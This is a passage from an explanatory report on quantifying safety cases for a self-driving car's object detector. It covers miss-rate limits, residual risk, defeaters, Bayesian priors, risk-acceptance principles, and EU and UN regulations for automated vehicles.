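All three therefore hold with at least 98.5% confidence, however the errors are related. Independent errors would give only slightly more, 98.51%.

Joint confidence falls as the safety case includes more miss rates. A fuller case might have 25 scenarios with four perception conditions each, for 100 miss rates in total. If each limit has a 0.5% chance of failing, the union bound guarantees only 50% joint confidence. Restoring 99% would require cutting that chance to at most 0.01% per limit, which raises the multiplier in the margin formula from 2.58 to 3.72. The limit for uncrowded scenes would then rise from 6.7% to about 7.4%, and the probability of 14 misses in an approach would be 2.8 times as high. Developers would need about twice as many test frames per leaf to keep the old margins.

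A joint confidence of 98.5% means that if developers repeated the whole test many times, all three limits would hold in at least 98.5% of the repetitions. It does not mean there is a 98.5% probability that the crash rate is below one per 5,000 km, because that probability also depends on everything the tests did not measure. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that their argument needs to treat confidence more systematically throughout.

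### Crashes outside the argument

The system can interrupt braking by missing the stopped car, by misjudging the car's position and concluding that it is not in the way, or by misjudging its speed and concluding that it is moving. Salay and colleagues exclude the last two errors by assuming that the system perceives a detected car correctly.

The top-level number partly covers position errors, because a badly misplaced box counts as a miss. The uncounted errors are small, and many are harmless. If the box is one metre too far away, the vehicle stops 3 metres behind the car instead of 4. But when a stopped car only partly blocks the lane, a sideways error of a few tens of centimetres can determine whether the planner brakes or drives past. Small position errors can also cause speed errors, because a tracker can infer speed from successive positions. At ten frames a second, a box that drifts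 by 10 cm per frame makes a stopped car appear to move at 1 m/s.

The safety case needs a separate scenario for phantom objects, the detector's false alarms. Without one, developers can reduce the published limit by lowering the detector's confidence threshold so that it misses fewer objects, even if the extra phantoms make the vehicle more dangerous overall.

All these crashes belong in the residual, which Salay and colleagues leave blank. Their suggested starting point, the 0.6% of reported US crashes outside the list of pre-crash scenarios, still needs a crash rate. With the human rate of about 2 crashes per million miles from the Adelard report, the residual would be:

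0.006 × 2 = 0.012 crashes per million miles

That is one crash per 134 million km, about 27,000 times rarer than the stopped-car limit allows. The figure is far too favourable because it uses a human driver's crash rate for the vehicle, and no one has yet shown that the vehicle drives as well as a human.

It makes more sense to apply the share to the vehicle's own total. If the limits for all listed scenarios add up to *A*, and a share *s* of the vehicle's crashes falls outside the list, the residual is:

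γ_res = A × s / (1 − s)

If crashes of unlisted kinds (the residual) make up 0.6% of all crashes, including them raises the total by 0.6%. A 10% share raises it by 11%, and a 50% share doubles it. An incomplete list therefore matters less than the assumption about runs of misses, which can change the result by a factor of 700.

This works only after the analysts have calculated a limit for every listed scenario, and the case study has a limit for just one. If stopped cars accounted for a fifth (an invented figure) of the vehicle's perception crashes, the total would be one crash per 1,000 km.

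Nobody knows *s* for automated vehicles in advance, either. They may crash for reasons that rarely or never apply to human drivers, such as braking hard on an empty road or missing a car because its paint reflects laser light badly. Some of these crashes would still fit a listed category, such as a rear-end collision, but the human frequencies would no longer apply.

Test driving can limit the residual without any list. If a vehicle drives 15,000 km without an unlisted crash, the residual is at most one crash per 5,000 km at 95% confidence. Adding the stopped-car limit gives a total of at most one crash per 2,500 km, with joint confidence of at least 93.5%. But if the same drive included no crashes at all, it would by itself limit the total to one per 5,000 km, which is lower than the sum.

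Bloomfield and Rushby handle completeness with a side-claim, a condition that must be true for a step in the argument to be valid. When an argument divides a claim by hazard, the side-claim is that the analysts have identified all the hazards and considered them singly and in combination. Evidence that they diligently applied an accepted method of hazard analysis might support it. Such evidence can justify accepting the list as complete but does not give a value for γ_res.

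### When an assumption fails

The argument assumes that every other component works as designed, and its result is very sensitive to the tracker, which keeps a car through nine missed detections. If a fault or a software update reduced this to five, a crash would take only 10 misses instead of 14. The limit would rise by a factor of about 64, to one crash every 80 km, although the detector and its test results had not changed. A safety case should therefore record the nine-frame value as a requirement on the tracker, so that anyone who changes it has to recalculate the limit.

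Wrong labels can make the detector look better than it is. A car that returns few laser pulses is hard for both the detector and the labellers to spot. Suppose the labellers overlooked 15 cars in the uncrowded test frames, about 1% of the total, and the detector missed them too. Counting them would raise the measured miss rate from 5.2% to 6.2% and its upper limit to 7.8%. The probability of 14 misses would then be about five times as high. Mistakes in the other direction, such as labelling a bush as a car, are safer because they only add false misses.

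Confidence intervals do not cover later changes in the operating environment either. If new kinds of vehicle raised the miss rate in uncrowded scenes to 8%, the probability of 14 misses would be seven times the published value for those scenes.

### Putting a number on the doubt

One response is to express confidence in each claim as a probability and calculate the resulting confidence in the top claim. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives one example for using numbers and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision makers understood the words "fair chance" differently, and a number would have exposed the disagreement. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

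They also give a formula for the effect of a possibly mistaken argument on risk:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not-ok

P_ok is the probability that the argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is, and R_not-ok is the risk without it. For the stopped car, suppose an assessor is 95% confident that misses are independent. If they are, the risk is 10⁻⁴ per approach. If not, take the all-or-nothing case from earlier, with a risk of 0.07:

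0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.0036

This is one crash per 280 approaches, or one every 140 km, and 97% of that rate comes from the 5% doubt about independence. The assessor would need to be 99.86% confident in independence for the doubt to contribute less than the published limit. Few people could honestly claim that much confidence in an untested assumption.

Propagating confidence through an argument is harder, because the right rule depends on how the claims fit together. Bloomfield and Rushby consider three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%. If all three must be true and nothing is known about how they are related, the doubts add up to 45%, which leaves a confidence of at least 55%. If they are independent lines of evidence for the same claim, confidence in that claim is 99.7%.

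For subclaims about separate parts of a problem, such as different operating conditions, the 2025 report recommends a weighted average. The perception conditions in the stopped-car case seem to fit this description, but the result depends on the weights. Suppose an assessor is 98% confident in the limit for uncrowded scenes and 50% confident in the limit for crowded ones. Weighting by how common the scenes are gives 96%. Weighting by their contributions to the published limit, 11% and 89%, gives 55%. The probability that both limits hold is a different quantity, and the assessor can guarantee only that it is at least 48%.

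Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and found, by changing the inputs to the methods' own published examples, that all of them could give implausible results. In one example, which Bloomfield and Rushby retell, the argument depends on a complete list of hazards. Reducing confidence in that list from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. With a method like that, the blank residual in the stopped-car case would barely change the calculated confidence.

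In another counterexample, 19 of 20 subclaims are strong and one is very weak, yet many methods still give high confidence in the parent claim. Splitting a strong claim into several can have a similar effect. The average of 95% and 50% is 72.5%, but if the stronger claim is split into ten claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method applies only to arguments that reviewers have already judged logically sound. It also multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim, so almost no confidence in the hazard list means almost no confidence in safety. This answers the hazard-list example. In the example with 20 subclaims, however, reviewers must reject the weak claim beforehand, because it would still not be apparent from the calculated result.

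Bloomfield and Rushby's own earlier methods had a related flaw. The methods multiplied confidences or added doubts, so deleting part of an argument increased confidence in its conclusion. For example, leaving wrong positions and speeds out of the stopped-car case could have raised confidence in it. Bloomfield and Rushby pointed out that such a deletion usually makes the remaining argument invalid, and they no longer recommend the two methods for general use. They also stress that the confidence values mean little in absolute terms and are mainly useful for comparing arguments.

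### Searching for defeaters

Assurance 2.0, the approach behind these methods, treats numerical confidence as secondary. Bloomfield and Rushby introduced it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), reporting that existing assurance cases were struggling with autonomous systems driven by machine learning. They want an argument to be indefeasible, meaning its authors have considered every credible objection and are confident that no remaining objection could change the decision.

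A defeater is a specific objection to a claim, a reasoning step or a piece of evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting ones, which are only reasons to doubt it. While a defeater is open, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. Closing it requires refuting it, changing the argument or the system, or showing that the remaining risk is negligible. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the approach to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, concludes that a case fails if a significant doubt can be neither eliminated nor mitigated.

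The stopped-car case includes the claim that no crash happens with fewer than 14 misses. A rebutting defeater is that five misses are enough to cause a crash if the stopped car comes into view late, as in the earlier example of a car just around a corner.

The driving policy does not refute this defeater, because it only describes what should happen, and the formal scenario includes such cars.

The authors could reply that the problem is too rare to matter. With independent misses, it adds only 2% to the limit, even if every approach begins this way. But that figure depends on independence. If a miss follows a miss 80% of the time, as in one of the earlier models, the probability of missing the car in all five frames is:

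0.067 × 0.8⁴ = 0.027

If one approach in 100 begins with a car that appears late, this adds 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ per approach, almost three times the whole published limit. The risk is therefore not negligible, and either the argument or the vehicle has to change.

Cars that appear late could be moved into a separate scenario, as suggested earlier. The dangerous pattern there is a miss in all of the first five frames, or at least 14 misses in total. The calculation then requires estimates of how often cars appear late and how often the detector misses such a car in all of the first five frames. About 3,000 recorded approaches with late-appearing cars, none with five initial misses, would limit the second probability to 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If a car appears late in one approach in 100, the five-miss pattern then adds at most 10⁻⁵ per approach, a tenth of the published limit. Alternatively,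 the vehicle could slow down before blind corners, which would require recalculating how many misses it can tolerate.

After the repair, the authors mark the defeater as addressed and keep it on record for later reviewers. Someone may then raise another defeater, which is that many trackers wait for several detections before they report a new object. If this tracker waits for three, three misses at the start are already enough to cause a crash.

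Reviewers can continue like this for a long time, and it is hard to say when they have looked hard enough. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to report the number of resolved defeaters next to the total. If the stopped-car case had five defeaters, four of them resolved, the score would be 4|5. This high score would be misleading if the unresolved defeater were the dependence between misses, which can outweigh all the others. *Defeater Cards* (2026) continues the work on characterising and managing defeaters.

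The application of Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's self-driving system does not yet go this far. For each piece of evidence, Chen and colleagues add a side-claim that someone has checked its quality, for example in an audit. They consider such qualitative criteria insufficient for complex evidence and leave numerical confidence to future work. Their spreadsheets have columns for claims, evidence and quality checks, but none for defeaters. In the stopped-car case, these checks might uncover bad labels, but they would probably miss the car around the corner, because every document could pass its audit even if the 14-miss claim were false.

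### Prior belief and crash-free driving

Conservative Bayesian inference combines a limited prior belief with a record of failure-free operation, and assumes the worst about whatever the prior leaves open. Bloomfield and Rushby explain its value for aircraft, where critical failures must occur less than about once in a billion hours. Without other information, *n* hours without a failure give only about a 50% chance of another *n* failure-free hours, so testing alone would take around 115,000 years. If engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no critical faults, *n* failure-free hours make another 10*n* likely.

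Nobody can claim that a detector with a 5% miss rate has no faults, so the stopped-car case needs a prior belief about a low crash rate instead. Suppose the developers are 90% confident that the vehicle crashes at most once per million km, and allow any higher rate for the other 10%. After *d* km without a crash, the expected crash rate is at most the largest value, over all higher rates *r*, of:

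[0.9 × a × e^(−ad) + 0.1 × r × e^(−rd)] / [0.9 × e^(−ad) + 0.1 × e^(−rd)]

Here *a* is one crash per million km. After 15,000 crash-free km, the worst-case expected rate is one crash per 276,000 km. If the developers start with 50% confidence, that rate is one per 51,000 km. Without a prior belief, the same drive supports only the 95% limit of one per 5,000 km. An expected rate and a 95% limit are different quantities, but the gap shows how much of the result comes from the prior.

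The stopped-car case cannot justify such a prior. Its published limit is 200 times higher than one crash per million km. Even the best estimate, one crash per 850,000 km, is slightly above that rate. It also covers only one scenario and assumes that misses are independent. Developers would need other evidence, such as tests of whole approaches or the record of a very similar vehicle.

The 15,000 km must also be representative of normal operation, with the system unchanged throughout. If the developers retrain the system, they would have to drive the distance again or show that the earlier results still apply. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that aircraft makers can build evidence gradually, by first justifying a few months of service with a few aircraft and then using that experience to justify more. A car company could expand its fleet in the same way, but early crashes would quickly undermine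 its case. In the example above, one crash during the 15,000 km would reduce the developers' confidence from 90% to as little as 27%.

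## What hazard rate would be safe enough, and what do regulators ask for?

Whether one crash per 5,000 km is acceptable depends on a limit that the stopped-car calculation cannot provide. Safety engineers commonly choose this limit using one of four principles. ISO 21448 lists all four as possible starting points and leaves the choice to the developer.

### Four principles for choosing a limit

GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good") is a principle from French railways that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable system already in use. The limit it sets depends on which existing system is chosen. The developer of a driverless taxi could compare it with human taxi drivers or with a driverless fleet already on the road. If regulators always chose the safest existing fleet, the limit would get stricter with every improvement.

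ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") comes from British law and requires developers to keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. There is usually also a ceiling on the risk that applies whatever the cost of meeting it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets this at a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year for members of the public. In the stopped-car case, an ALARP assessor would ask why the vehicle brakes at only 2.86 m/s² in an emergency, when 8 m/s² would lower the calculated limit by a factor of about 700. Ordinary cars can brake that hard on a dry road, so the developers would need a good reason for braking more gently, such as standing passengers. Labelling more test frames would not satisfy the assessor, because it would lower the calculated limit without making the vehicle safer.

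MEM (minimum endogenous mortality) starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, which European railway engineers put at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, for children aged 5 to 15. Because people are exposed to many technical systems, a new one may add at most a twentieth of this, or 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year. For someone who rides in the vehicle for an hour a day, that is:

10⁻⁵ / 365 = 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour

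The fourth principle, a positive risk balance, requires automated vehicles to cause less harm in total than human drivers do. Total harm can fall even if one group, such as pedestrians, is harmed more. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk* therefore adds regulatory, legal and ethical issues to the question of whether a vehicle is safe enough.

### A budget for each kind of harm

None of these principles gives a target for an object detector. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to divide an overall limit into parts that engineers can design for.

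Engineers usually follow the ISO 26262 method of listing dangerous situations and rating the risk in each. Warg and colleagues argue that this method suits automated driving poorly because the number of situations is practically infinite and the vehicle's own decisions affect how often it meets them. For example, a vehicle instructed to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² for comfort will keep enough distance that it rarely needs to brake much harder than 4 m/s². The same objection applies to ISCaP wherever it treats exposure to these situations as a fixed input.

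The risk norm starts from consequences instead. Developers define classes of harm, such as light injuries, moderate injuries and deaths, and set a maximum frequency for each. They can add classes for lesser harm, such as dented bodywork or a frightened pedestrian. They then divide all possible incidents into types, for instance collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h. For every class of harm *j*, the frequencies from all *n* incident types must stay below the limit:

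f_j1 + f_j2 + … + f_jn < f_j

One incident type can use part of several budgets. In a hypothetical example from Warg and colleagues, 70% of slow collisions with pedestrians and cyclists cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. If the vehicle is allowed one such collision per million hours, these collisions use 0.7 per million hours of the light-injury budget and 0.3 per million hours of the moderate-injury budget. Each incident type then becomes a safety goal with its own maximum frequency.

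Sorting incidents by who is hit and how fast makes the list of goals complete by definition, since every collision fits into a category. ISCaP's residual remains, however, because developers still have to show that the vehicle meets each goal, and a situation that nobody analysed can lead to any of these collisions.

Warg and colleagues want each budget to cover every cause, including software faults, broken hardware and sensor limits. They also suggest that several redundant sensing systems, each with a modest target, could together meet a very strict one. But Cao and colleagues found that camera and lidar misses overlap, so the combined target may be much harder to reach than multiplying the individual targets would suggest.

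Warg and colleagues set no limits, and describe what is safe enough as an open question on which society and customers have a say. They concede that writing down a permitted number of deaths may seem controversial, but reply that current standards contain the same judgement less openly. How developers divide the budget also raises ethical questions. Warg and colleagues consider it hardly acceptable to assign all the permitted deaths to collisions with children, even if the total is lower than for human drivers.

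### From deaths per hour to missed cars

Salay and colleagues did not set a target for the stopped car. A footnote to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives one starting point. Its indicative limit is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. At 40 km/h, this is one death per 400 million km.

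The percentages in the allocation below are invented, and the assumption that one crash in 1,000 is fatal isn't based on data either. In the case study, the car drives at 40 km/h and meets a stopped car every 500 metres, which gives 80 approaches an hour.

| Step | Factor | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths | EU figure | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour |
| Collisions with a vehicle ahead | 20% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour |
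| The vehicle ahead is stopped | 50% | 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour |
| Missed detections are the cause | 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour |
| Crashes, fatal or not | × 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour |
| Crashes per approach | ÷ 80 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

This permits one crash into a stopped car per 8 million km. The published limit of one per 5,000 km is 1,600 times too high. The best estimate, which ignores sampling error, is still about ten times too high.

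If misses were independent between frames, the detector could miss the car in up to 4.3% of frames and still meet the target, which is not far below the 5.2% measured in uncrowded scenes. Without independence, meeting the same target means permanently missing at most one car in 16 million. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing whole approaches would take about 48 million approaches without a failure.

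The weakest number in the table is probably the share of crashes that are fatal. If one crash in 10,000 were fatal, the vehicle could crash ten times as often and still meet the target for deaths. But the inequality has to hold for every class of harm. Suppose the norm also allows 10⁻⁵ light injuries per hour, missed stopped cars get the same 5% of that budget, and one crash in four causes a light injury. The vehicle may then have only 2 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour, so light injuries set the stricter limit.

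### Comparison with human drivers and a driverless fleet

The human crash rate quoted earlier from the Adelard report, about 2 per million miles, is one crash of any kind per 800,000 km. If a fifth of those crashes involved a stopped car (an invented share), human drivers would hit one every 4 million km. The published limit is 800 times this human rate, and the best estimate is about five times it. The real gap is probably smaller, because drivers leave many minor bumps unreported, whereas the calculation counts every crash.

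Driverless fleets now provide a second comparison. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles (about 435 million km) through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A fleet that hit a stopped car once per 5,000 km would have hit about 87,000 of them over that distance. Waymo's cars use different sensors and software from the case study, so this comparison doesn't test PointPillars, but it gives a sense of how weak the published limit is.

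The 82% applies to injuries and cannot be assumed to hold for deaths, which are much rarer. At the German rate of at least 250 million km per death, human drivers would cause fewer than two deaths in 435 million km. Even zero deaths over that distance would show, at 95% confidence, only that a fleet's rate is below one per 145 million km. That would not be enough to show that the fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers.

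A fleet's crash rate and a limit for one component also measure different things. The fleet rate covers the whole vehicle in the places where it has driven, usually over several software versions, and may include crashes that other drivers caused. The stopped-car limit covers one version of a detector, one kind of error and one scenario, and developers can calculate it before the vehicle drives. A fleet can have a good record despite a poor detector if a second sensor finds most of the cars the detector misses, and a bad planner can cause crashes even when the detector is excellent.

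Each can still be used to check the other. If a fleet with this detector hit stopped cars more often than once per 5,000 km, and chance could not explain the difference, at least one leaf value or assumption would be wrong. A lower crash rate would not confirm the calculation, because the calculation gives only an upper limit, and any rate below that limit is compatible with it.

Fleet recordings are a better check than crash counts. With a stopped car every 500 metres, 435 million km contain 870 million approaches. Developers could examine a sample to find out how often the detector misses a car at least 14 times, how often cars come into view late, and whether one stopped car every 500 metres is realistic. Most test programmes could not collect the 48 million approaches needed above, but a large fleet would cover them in 24 million km.

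The calculation also helps developers judge whether a good record will last. If a software update left the tracker able to bridge only five misses, they could see the limit rise 64-fold before releasing the update, whereas the fleet's record would show the problem only after more crashes.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems in two votes. The two sets of rules are identical but belong to different treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and does not provide for mutual recognition.

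Press reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News (2026) expected them to do so in about a month, while a UN official quoted by CTV News expected January 2027. For Regulation No. 185, a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027.

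No single date applies to the global technical regulation in the same way. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that the vote itself establishes the regulation, and that each country then decides through its own process how much of it to put into national law. The law firm Sidley considers it almost certain in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations.

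The proposal submitted for the June vote is ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document a safety case, and monitor their vehicles after deployment. Sidley adds that the safety management system needs periodic internal and external audits. Authorities can demand further tests if they find the evidence unconvincing.

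The rules do not appear to set a numerical crash rate. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the January 2026 draft, and the summary of the June version mentions none. One qualitative requirement in the draft is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this requires a rate of zero, which no amount of testing could prove. In practice, the manufacturer has to argue in the safety case that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

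The standard of comparison is a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this as a general concept, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, and does not favour any particular method. The standard is stricter than the average driver, because crash statistics include drunk and distracted people. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 82% lower than that of the human drivers in its comparison. If careful drivers crashed half as often as those drivers (an invented ratio), Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than that of careful drivers.

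An older regulation, UN Regulation No. 157, applies the idea to individual situations. It has been in force since January 2021 for limited automated driving and includes two driver models for three kinds of motorway event. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the models separate crashes the system is expected to avoid from those that cannot be prevented. A competent and careful driver would almost always stop for a stationary car in plain view. If regulators judged the case study this way, its developers could hardly defend a crash into such a car by pointing out that people sometimes have them too.

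The next phase of the UN work may produce measurable criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed amendments in October 2026 that include objective criteria for classifying incidents, thresholds for the change in speed during a crash, and indicators that give early warning of safety problems. The working group is also due to discuss the assessment of competent and careful driving at its next meeting, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

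### The European Union's indicative figure

EU law comes closer to specifying a number. The European Commission's 2022 regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is close to GAMAB, with human driving as the existing system. The regulation also lists missed detections among the possible causes of hazards that developers must address even when nothing in the vehicle is broken.

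The figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is only an example of an acceptance criterion. The manufacturer defines its own criteria, taking into account accident data, careful human driving and the state of the art, where such information is available. It may use a different measure if it can show that the result involves no unreasonable risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment mainly about automated parking, leaves that footnote unchanged. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for automated parking tests.

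A manufacturer could therefore use the EU figure as the top-level target and allocate it as in the table above. The regulation does not specify what share a detector or a scenario should get, so the manufacturer would have to justify the allocation in its safety case.

### What the standards ask for

Under ISO 21448:2022, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe it, developers first identify hazards and specify acceptance criteria. They then estimate the risk from the causes they have found, test known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the risk fails the criteria at any step, they must modify the system. Otherwise, they evaluate the remaining risk before deployment and keep looking for new problems afterwards.

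Under ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 guidance, developers need to set safety requirements for the AI component and argue, using test results, that it meets them. For the stopped car, they would have to state a permitted miss rate and defend the 67 crowded frames as enough evidence that the detector stays within it. The document does not specify a universal permitted miss rate.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition dates from 2023, focuses on the safety case as a whole. It lists many topics that the case must address and requires independent assessment, but it sets no maximum acceptable crash rate. Developers must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can reveal a false claim during operation. An obvious indicator for the stopped car is the share of approaches with at least 14 misses. If that share were clearly above 1 in 10,000,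 the published argument would be wrong even if the vehicle had never hit anything.
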